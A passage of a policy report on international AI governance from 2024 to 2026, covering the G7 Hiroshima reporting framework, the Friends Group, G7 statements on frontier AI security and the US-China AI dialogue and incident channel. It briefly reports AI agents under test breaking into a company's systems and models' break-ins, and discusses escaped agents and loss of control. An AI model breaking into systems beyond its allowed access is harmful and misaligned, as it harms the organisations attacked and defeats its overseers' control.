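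The cooperation also faced little strain. Its members are mostly allies, they had made no binding promises, and none had to delay a model or reveal a secret. A new minister who disliked the word "safety" could change the name and the priorities, which was easier than leaving. Agreements that require so little can last a long time, as the naval talks between Washington and Moscow did, but their survival is weak evidence that governments would keep a more demanding promise after an election. A duty to share pre-release test results within a fixed time would test this better, because a government would have to pass on a company's secrets even during a trade dispute.

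## Reporting, new members and the turn to security in the Hiroshima process, 2024 to 2026

While the AI safety institutes were learning to run the same tests, the G7 took the simpler approach of asking companies what they do about risk. In 2023 its members had promised to develop tools for monitoring the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. Ministers agreed in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, to build a reporting framework, and the G7 held a trial of it that year, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025) ("Report on International Developments"). By the end of the year the members had agreed on the framework's questions, and the OECD opened it on 7 February 2025.

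Over the next two years, more companies filed reports and more countries declared their support. The G7 governments also grew more worried about what the most capable models could do, and they discussed this mostly among themselves.

### How the reporting framework works

The framework is a questionnaire in which an organisation describes how it applies the code's eleven actions. In its guide for newcomers, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists seven sections:

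1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. transparency reports on advanced AI systems
4. internal governance, incident management and transparency
5. authenticating content and tracing its origin
6. research and investment to make AI safer and reduce risks to society
7. advancing human and global interests.

Developers, providers and deployers of advanced AI may report if they are based in an eligible jurisdiction. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to answer every question, attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again at least every twelve months. The OECD publishes the reports in full and can also ask for supporting information, which it keeps private.

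The OECD's staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Suppose a company writes that outside experts tested whether its new model could help with biological weapons, and links to a summary. The staff would confirm that the link opens, but would not ask how long the experts had, what they found, or whether the company released the model anyway.

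Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear on an OECD web page under the "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. The only penalty is removal from the page, which can happen if an organisation misses the yearly deadline, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers, or acts in a way that is "not in line with its submission".

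This last ground for removal concerns whether a company described itself accurately, not whether it followed the code. A company that truthfully reported weak security would be at less risk of removal than one that exaggerated its security. Since the OECD doesn't investigate, it would presumably learn of a false answer only from a journalist, an employee or a government. Public reports make false answers easier to discover, because they give insiders specific claims to contradict. But this is a lighter check than the one under the Paris Agreement on climate, where experts review what countries submit.

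### What the first reports showed

Nineteen organisations, seven of them Japanese, had published reports by April 2025. This count comes from 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* ("G7 digital ministers issue chair's statement on frontier AI safety; high-level group an option"), a Japanese news-site article that draws on government documents. A twentieth organisation had published by June, and the total reached 25 by May 2026. The OECD analysed the first twenty reports in September 2025, and its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* describes the results as preliminary.

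According to WAM's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the respondents included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telecommunications companies, advisory firms and research institutions. The OECD found that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing. Large technology companies tended to be ahead, especially in assessing risks to society. Apart from some large firms, few organisations used watermarks or other technical means of showing where content came from.

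The findings rely on self-reports from companies that volunteered, which are probably more careful than average. The result on watermarks is the most believable of the three, because a company has no obvious reason to understate its efforts. The code asks for such labels only "where technically feasible", and the large firms had evidently found them feasible for at least some products.

Respondents to the first version wrote most of their answers as free text, which made comparison hard. In an invented example, one company might write that it "conducts rigorous red-teaming with internal and external experts before every major release". Another might report that twelve outside testers spent 400 hours trying to get its model to help with cyberattacks and succeeded twice, and that it delayed the release by a month to fix the problem. The second answer is much more informative, but it doesn't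 show that the second company is more careful, because the first may have done the same work and chosen not to describe it. The second company may even look worse, since only it admitted that its safeguards failed.

More numbers would help only up to a point. The American, British and Singaporean institutes got different scores for the same model on the same mathematics problems until they compared their code. Two companies that each published a pass rate for their own private tests would differ much more in method, with nobody comparing their code.

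### Version 2.0, and who kept the promise to use it

The OECD launched a second version of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, the day before G7 digital ministers met there. Model developers, application developers and deployers now answer the questions most relevant to their roles (OECD, 2026). The new version covers AI agents, and respondents can refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue. The seven sections stayed the same, but respondents now pick many of their answers from a list. Organisations from seven countries had piloted the new version.

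Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said at the launch that the main aim was to attract smaller firms, which seldom have a compliance department. He put the number of reports in the first year at 25. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* ("Hiroshima AI is still looking for speakers to become a world standard"), an article in the French trade publication Alliancy, called the result modest for an initiative of the main G7 economies.

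Set answers are easier to count, but they can hide important differences. If both companies in the invented example ticked a box for external red-teaming, they would look identical. Japan's government has also made the questionnaire easier to answer. *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要*, a summary of the guide for newcomers from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, explains that the guide analyses earlier answers question by question and presents common points and best practices. A small firm could use this to learn what good practice looks like, but also to write a convincing answer without changing anything it does.

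A longer list of reports may not add much information about the most dangerous models. In 2023 the G7 worried about models that might help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, and only a few companies develop such models. A firm that builds a customer service tool on another company's model can usefully explain how it protects customers' data, but its report adds almost nothing about those dangers. A missing report from a leading developer could therefore matter more than thirty new ones from such firms.

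By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under the new version. Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune*, citing Le Monde, put the number at 56 and described them all as new to the process, but several, including Google and OpenAI, had taken part in the first round. The OECD's list includes many French organisations, among them Capgemini, Mistral AI and the Paris public transport operator RATP, as well as Amazon, Canada's Cohere, several large Japanese companies and a South Korean preparatory school. Anthropic, which had reported before, is not on the list.

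| Date | Organisations | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 | Published a report under the first version |
| May 2026 | 25 | Published a report under the first version |
| May 2026 | 56 | Pledged to report under version 2.0 |
| October 2026 | 31 | Published a report under version 2.0 |

The 31 reports were public by 2 October 2026, a month after the OECD's cutoff for its next analysis. Seven again came from Japanese companies, as 春夏冬 noted. At least 25 of the 56 organisations that pledged in May had still not published a report. They hadn't necessarily broken their word, because the OECD accepts reports at any time, but the pledges overstated how many reports there would be by the autumn. The new version, with a simpler form and a launch alongside a G7 meeting, had produced six more reports than the first.

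### The Friends Group

Governments outside the G7 can support the process by joining the Friends Group. Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, launched it at an OECD ministerial meeting in May 2024. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reports that it started with about 49 countries and regions, and that Kishida said its members would work to implement the principles and the code. By August 2026 it had 70 members, including the European Union.

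Joining commits a government to very little. Japan describes the group as a voluntary framework for countries that support the "spirit" of the process. A member does not have to put the code into law, test any model or persuade its companies to report. This probably explains much of the growth, since Japan could invite both governments with no AI laws and governments with strict ones, and none would have to change anything.

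Japan hosted the group's second in-person meeting in Tokyo in March 2026. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that 34 of the 66 members attended, nine of them represented by a minister or someone of similar rank, and that Brazil came as an observer. According to the ministry, about 40 members had attended the first meeting a year earlier, so attendance fell even though membership grew.

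The meeting produced an action plan, which members carry out "on a voluntary basis". The plan lists workshops on the reporting framework, seminars, websites for sharing experience, and training courses run by the World Bank and Japan (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). It names ministries or regulators from only four member countries as project leaders: Japan, Egypt, Singapore and Thailand. Companies and international organisations lead most of the other projects. Some of their entries describe work they were doing anyway. For example, Autodesk, an American software company, mentions the free access to its products that it has given more than 150 million students and educators.

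Other projects could help the code spread. Singapore and Japan planned to map it against the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) guide to AI governance. If the two texts largely overlap, a company in Jakarta could meet both with one set of documents, and the code's content would reach ASEAN countries whether or not they joined the group. SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced systems. The plan sets no target for how many members should adopt the code or how many of their companies should report, so members will have little to measure progress against at next year's meeting.

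### A club with a wider membership

Seven wealthy countries and the EU began the Hiroshima process, so it could be criticised as a rich countries' club. One test is who belongs to the Friends Group. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries that had joined by October 2025. Of these, 37 were members of the OECD and another five belonged to the EU but not the OECD. Brunei, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are also rich, which leaves twelve countries outside these categories.

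The twelve include India, Indonesia and Nigeria, which together have nearly two billion people. Recent members have also come mostly from poorer regions. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt joined during 2025, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026) ("Report on International and Domestic Developments") also lists the Philippines, Senegal and Peru as members by February 2026. But the October list included only three African countries, and China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa were missing.

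Membership of the Friends Group is weak evidence of influence, because the G7 wrote the code and agreed the questionnaire, and governments in the group support texts that others drafted. Hisayuki Fujii, Japan's communications minister, told his G7 colleagues in October 2026 that the group was a way to share the G7's values around the world. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents cooperation with the Global South partly as a means of "promoting the global expansion of Japan's AI business". In both descriptions, ideas and products spread outwards from the G7. Thailand planned to collect Southeast Asian views on an OECD policy toolkit, which would send some ideas the other way, but this would not give those countries a say in the code itself.

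The meeting at which Fujii spoke is better evidence than the membership list. It covered the security of advanced AI and the protection of young people online. 春夏冬 reports that France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, but only to the discussion of young people. All except Brazil belonged to the Friends Group. Only the G7 members and the OECD took part in the discussion of advanced AI security.

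So the process has answered the criticism on support, but not on authorship or the most sensitive discussions. Joining may still be sensible for a government without advanced AI developers, because it is free and brings training for officials and students. The Friends Group requires less of outsiders than the Basel Accord did, but it also offers them less, since it has no benefit comparable to access to financial markets in New York and London.

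### An American restriction, and the summit in Evian

The G7 governments had begun to change their vocabulary by the time France took over the presidency in 2026. In 2023 they wrote about "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but the digital ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026 uses "secure, responsible and trustworthy" (G7, 2026). Britain's AI safety institute and the international network of institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

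The change went a little beyond wording. The ministers recognised risks from design flaws, weak cybersecurity, and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They did not mention models that copy themselves, though the G7 had asked developers in 2023 to look for this risk. They promised "a pro-innovation approach" to the risks they listed. They also commended the revised reporting framework, and said that France would start discussions with members of the institutes' network and others on making risk assessments easier to compare.

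Within two weeks the other members had a more pressing problem, because President Trump told Anthropic in June 2026 to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, citing national security (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). *Países del G7 aumentan la presión sobre OpenAI, Anthropic y otras tecnológicas* (2026), in the Mexican magazine Expansión, reports more narrowly that Anthropic suspended access to the most advanced version of one model. Experts were particularly concerned about Mythos, which Anthropic had built to find flaws in software. Such a model can help defenders repair their systems but also help attackers break into them.

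Until then, America's allies had mainly wanted to know whether American developers were careful. Now they also had to worry about whether they could use the models. If a German bank runs old software with an undiscovered flaw and loses access to the best tool for finding it, the bank remains exposed to a criminal group that obtains a similar model a year later. Keeping such a model from foreign users protects the United States from some attacks, but it also makes it harder for allies to defend themselves.

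Without exemptions, a ban on all foreign nationals would also have kept out testers from the British and Japanese institutes, so a government could withdraw in a day what the companies had agreed to over two years. The US-UK memorandum would not have protected the British testers, because it included no right to test models.

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. In a joint statement, they pledged closer coordination on advanced AI and told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how it might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give non-US partners access to advanced American models. The Straits Times reported that the partners could be countries or companies, and that they would use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. Executives from Anthropic,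 OpenAI and Google joined the leaders for lunch, where Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that the EU's use of the best models was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected.

If the partners were countries, each government would have to promise to keep the models secure throughout its territory and would need a way to make universities and firms comply. If they were companies, Washington could approve a few banks and power companies one by one and refuse the rest, while their home governments had little influence over who was chosen. Access could in principle also become a reward for joining a wider agreement, but the leaders in Evian were looking for a way around a restriction that one of them had just imposed.

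Unlike the 2023 code, a trusted partners scheme would require the United States to give something up, because it would be letting others use something valuable and dangerous. It would have good reason to ask for firm promises and checks in return. This makes the scheme harder to negotiate than the code, but it also gives the G7 its first real opportunity to write commitments definite enough that a government could break them.

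### The chair's statement of October 2026

Some officials wanted a permanent body. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an organisation to deal with AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). A month later, the digital ministers considered something smaller.

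The members met online on 20 October with France in the chair, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones. A chair's statement is usually easier to issue than a joint declaration because it gives the host's account of the discussion. The wording that 春夏冬 quotes from the Japanese government's provisional translation fits this. The French presidency recognised the risks as "inherently global", while the members only "were able to consider" ways to coordinate better.

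In the statement, France described two sources of danger. One is the models themselves, through cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The other is people who misuse them for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The May declaration had not mentioned loss of control, so the G7's concerns had widened again within five months. The ministers also discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release.

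According to the statement's most important passage, G7 members need a coordinated approach to understanding and sharing information about risks and incidents involving frontier models. This went beyond the 2023 texts, in which the governments had not promised to warn one another. But the governments still set no deadline, named no office to receive warnings and did not define an incident, so a government that did not warn the others about an escaped model would not have broken any promise.

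Coordination is difficult partly because the G7 divides the subject among four groups of officials. One works on digital policy, one brings together national cybersecurity agencies, and one consists of cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities. The fourth, the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, belongs to the foreign ministries. If a new model began finding serious flaws in the software that banks use for payments, the cybersecurity agencies would discuss the flaws, the financial experts would discuss the banks, and the digital officials would contact the developer. If a hostile state were already exploiting the flaws, diplomats would discuss that separately.

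The ministers therefore considered, as one option among several, a dedicated high-level group to link these channels, including during fast-moving, serious incidents. They did not decide to create it. They preferred to build on existing work, and the statement mentions the institutes' network, international standards bodies, the OECD and the Hiroshima reporting framework. The framework is poorly suited to emergencies, since companies report once a year and the OECD publishes what they write. The group could at most learn from these reports which developers claim to have a procedure for handling incidents.

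Whether the group is formed will depend largely on the United States, because it takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. The American government could find the group useful, since most of the leading developers are American and the government would often be the first to know of a problem. Or it might prefer to decide case by case whom to tell, as it did with access to Anthropic's models.

France meanwhile looked for partners outside the G7. On 9 November it joined Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in a declaration that companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) credits the Hiroshima process with helping to lay the groundwork and repeats the October phrase about risks being "inherently global". The signatories go further than the G7 had by committing to a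 common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with independent evaluation.

Canada and France were the only G7 countries on the list that day. Japan, which had started the Hiroshima process, was not on it, although the Japanese company Sakana AI was. The declaration remained open to new signatures, so a government missing on the first day had not necessarily refused to sign. France did get American companies to sign a text on independent evaluation before the American government had signed it.

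## The US-China dialogue and incident channel, 2026

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up an incident channel, a standing line through which either government can warn the other of a serious AI incident. It was the second of their three meetings between May and November, after Beijing and before Shenzhen. In October the G7's digital ministers discussed sharing information about AI incidents but did not promise to do it, although their governments trust each other far more than the United States and China do.

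### Why the talks revived

The Trump administration took up the idea of an emergency channel in the spring of 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing over Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the new discussions. People in industry and government saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and healthcare systems.

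The two governments may have been alarmed about different things. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 Geneva talks, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", which sounds more like fear of falling behind than of an accident. Some in Washington distrust talks with a rival in that position. The Los Angeles Times describes earlier negotiations, over China's entry into the World Trade Organization and over cybersecurity, in which Washington later concluded it had got the worse deal.

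Just before the Beijing summit in May, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted to "open up a conversation" about a channel and had not settled how formal it should be. The United States was still proposing an alert system in September, so the summit did not create one.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. By September, prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter rules for weeks, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). These events probably made a channel easier to justify, but the evidence for their influence is mostly their timing, because the published wording on the channel doesn't mention any incident. The role of Mythos is better documented because officials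 gave it as the reason.

### Two texts from the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials discussed AI on the weekend before the September summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the talks alongside trade consultations. China's commerce ministry confirmed the connection, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) ("Commerce ministry: the two sides held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism"). The dialogue was the first only under that mechanism, because officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva.

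Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva session, but the new talks were led by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, who also handle trade. Both are senior enough to make agreements, and trade gives them regular reasons to meet. But the arrangement also ties AI to disputes over tariffs and export controls. A disagreement about soybeans could plausibly delay a meeting about AI, since American officials had reportedly paused a technology deal with Britain over food standards and a digital tax.

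According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The presidents then met, and on 25 September Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, however, the White House announced the dialogue and the channel in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. China's State Council published its own version the next day.

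| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
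| Who runs the channel | Not stated | Not stated |
| What triggers a warning | Not stated | Not stated |

Apart from these differences, the two passages, as ChinaTechNews quotes them, match almost word for word. Officials must have negotiated the wording together, even though each government published it separately. Matching texts are nearly as good as a joint statement as evidence of agreement between two governments.

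The difference in names is odd because the White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". Researchers usually reserve that term for systems far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. Both governments evidently mean the same technology, and nobody seems to read the American text literally, which might exclude every system that exists today. Still, a text that other states could join would have to choose one name and define it.

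The gaps at the bottom of the table matter more. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments promised to help set up a channel but not to use it, so both could appoint staff and answer test calls without ever reporting anything.

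The most specific commitment was the date of the next exchange, which outsiders can check. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit as a whole, though the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

American officials also wanted to limit the dialogue. Within days of the summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports, and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He might not object to adding countries to a warning line, since it controls nobody's technology. But his comments suggest that the administration would resist any plan to turn the dialogue into the first stage of a multilateral treaty.

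### What Bessent said the dialogue was for

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's aims on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. Neither topic is in the September wording on AI.

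The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for more cooperation on trade, science and technology, and culture, and for careful handling of differences, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' in talks with China at Shenzhen APEC"). The report attributes the plan to exchange testing methods only to Bessent, so the plan is best treated as an American hope until China confirms it.

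An exchange on testing could be almost harmless or very sensitive. American and Chinese officials could safely compare advice on checking an automated grader against human judgement. If they swapped the questions they use to test whether a model can help design a pathogen, each side would learn what the other knows about pathogens and what its tests would miss. Even the friendly governments in the network of AI safety institutes have not settled how much to share in such cases, so the United States would probably show Chinese testers very little.

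In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next"), published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is a much larger request than Bessent's, because each government would have to impose the shared duty on its own companies, whereas officials can exchange best practices without changing domestic rules.

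The Chinese state newspaper China Daily responded to Bessent's speech two days later with an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) ("China-US dialogue and cooperation on AI helps manage risk"). It supported the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. China had made the same complaint in Geneva, but this time it did not dismiss the discussion of risk.

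### What the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The most widely reported result comes from Bessent's interview with the American television channel CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He also said both sides agree that nobody should launch a major military operation without involving a human.

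These are three different promises. If a general approves an attack on an enemy air base, and AI-controlled drones then choose and strike two hundred targets without asking anyone, the army has kept the third promise because a human took part in launching the operation. It has broken the first because the drones made military decisions by themselves. Whether it has kept the second depends on whether a "major military action" means the whole attack or each strike. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"), a Czech report, raises the same problem and notes that the American administration has not explained how much human involvement would be enough.

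The Chinese accounts don't settle the matter either. According to Xinhua's account in Global Times (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He was speaking about AI in general, and the account does not present his remarks as an agreement between the two presidents. Centrum.cz found that the Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting has similar language on human control but no specific limits on military systems.

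The accounts are compatible, because an army that kept humans involved in major operations would be acting in the spirit of Xi's remark. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. If the Chinese army later fielded a weapon that chose its own targets, Beijing could say it had never announced a rule against one. The sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in 2024 was much narrower, but it is better documented, because both governments reported it.

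Trump described the result more loosely. At the White House on 20 November he said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). He told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in these quoted remarks, in the September wording on AI, or in the declaration that three presidents issued in Shenzhen. Trump's tone had changed since September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails at all, but he named no rule that either country would adopt.

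| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI and an incident channel | Matching texts from both governments, September |
| Exchanges on testing models before release | Bessent's speech, 10 November |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November |
| AI always under human control | Xi's call in Shenzhen, as Xinhua reported it |
| A dialogue on reducing nuclear risks | Joint declaration by China, Russia and the US, 19 November |

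Both armed forces have reasons to interpret the military understanding narrowly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. He warned that without clear limits on what must stay under human control, commanders under pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations. In the United States, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Frudd notes that Congress has not passed two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human accountability and skills in the armed forces.

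Neither government has said how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be at least as hard as it is for nuclear decisions, because the understanding covers far more weapons.

### The declaration by China, Russia and the United States

Vladimir Putin joined Xi and Trump in Shenzhen on the same day. In their four-point declaration (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026), the presidents committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to raise production of refined petroleum, and warned the International Criminal Court against abusing its jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons, but did not mention AI.

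The omission is striking because Russia was the only recognised nuclear power that had not yet affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. One more line under the fourth point would have added Russia's affirmation. The omission does not prove that Russia refused, since the three presidents may never have discussed the commitment. The three countries could still discuss it in their new dialogue on nuclear risks.

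### Whether rivalry limits the agreement

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules cover remote access, in which a Chinese organisation rents computing power from a data centre outside China. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said after the summit that the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only with a licence.

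Export controls are good evidence that rivalry limits what the two countries can agree on. They are meant to keep China behind, and an agreement to slow development would require the United States to give up part of the lead they protect. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said on his return. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

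Rivalry could also discourage the openness that warnings require. If a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent running on rented chips in a third country, a useful warning to Washington would include the location of the data centre, but Washington could then cut off the company's access to it. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, and of stripping out safety protections in the process. It did not accuse the Chinese government of approving this. An American company whose models had been distilled would be unlikely to want its government to send Beijing technical details of a failure.

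The rivalry extends to other countries. On 15 November the State Department released the San Francisco Declaration, a non-binding text meant to protect AI supply chains from dependence on China. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an opinion article in Hong Kong's The Standard, lists Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore among the signatories. Yet within days Australia agreed to hold its own dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical AI projects with Chinese leaders.

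Rivals arguably need an incident channel more than friends do. If an American company's AI agent broke into a British hospital, British officials would call people they already knew in Washington, and few would suspect an attack by the American state. If the same agent disabled a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might well suspect a state attack and retaliate. A prompt warning that the agent had escaped, with advice on how to stop it, could prevent that. Kelly and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before the first crisis. Officials who have dealt with each other for years have some basis for judging whether a sudden warning is sincere.

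One objection is that a hostile government could launch an attack deliberately, then use the same line to report an escaped agent and ask for restraint. The American and Soviet navies had less of this problem after 1972, because each could see what the other's ships were doing. An AI warning is easier to fake, so the country that receives one will want evidence. The channel can prevent a misunderstanding between governments that both want to avoid a conflict, but it offers little protection against a government that wants one.

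The two arguments mostly concern different promises. The chip rules are a strong reason to doubt that Washington and Beijing will soon agree to limit or delay their most powerful models, but weaker evidence against a warning line, which would not require either country to slow down. The meeting in Shenzhen went ahead three days after the rules came out, and Xi asked there for closer coordination on AI risks. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" in the same interview in which he praised the understanding on military AI. Both governments seem able to talk about accidents while competing over chips, though neither has yet had to share anything that would help the other compete.

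### After Shenzhen

The dialogue's meeting had not yet taken place when the presidents left Shenzhen. Both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date, according to a Taiwanese report, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue takes the stage"). Whether the session took place remains unconfirmed. Elsewhere in the trade talks, a group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* ("China and the US advance in talks on farm trade"). The group announced no specific agreements.

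Relations then became tenser. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts had already said that the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington would test the new goodwill. At the end of November, three American departments and agencies warned companies that new Chinese regulations could expose their assets to seizure and their staff to travel restrictions. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* ("China responds to Washington's warning to its companies ahead of the Miami summit") also reports that the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time on 14 and 15 December, at the G20 summit in Miami, but tariffs may leave them little time for AI because the truce will be so close to expiring.

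China has sought support elsewhere for rules on military AI. After talks in Beijing, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement backing stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations in it, according to Elbalad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* ("China and the Netherlands agree to strengthen international cooperation on regulating military AI"), which cites the South China Morning Post. China therefore agreed on a general text with an American ally soon after Shenzhen, while its understanding with the United States on military AI rested on a television interview. The UN is also where the Trump administration least wants such rules to be made.

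## Attempts at worldwide agreement, 2023 to 2026

Most governments had no part in the early agreements on AI. In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts chosen by the Secretary-General, published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which counted the countries involved in seven leading initiatives outside the UN: the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The members of the G7 had taken part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, had taken part in none.

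The G7 and the G20 choose their own members, so the count partly measured who belongs to them. Wider forums have since formed, and an agreement among a few states could reach many more through one of them. So far, these forums have adopted some wording from the Hiroshima texts, but almost none of the parts that would require difficult action.

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, two days after the G7 published its code. Three more followed.

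| Summit | Main text | Who supported it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
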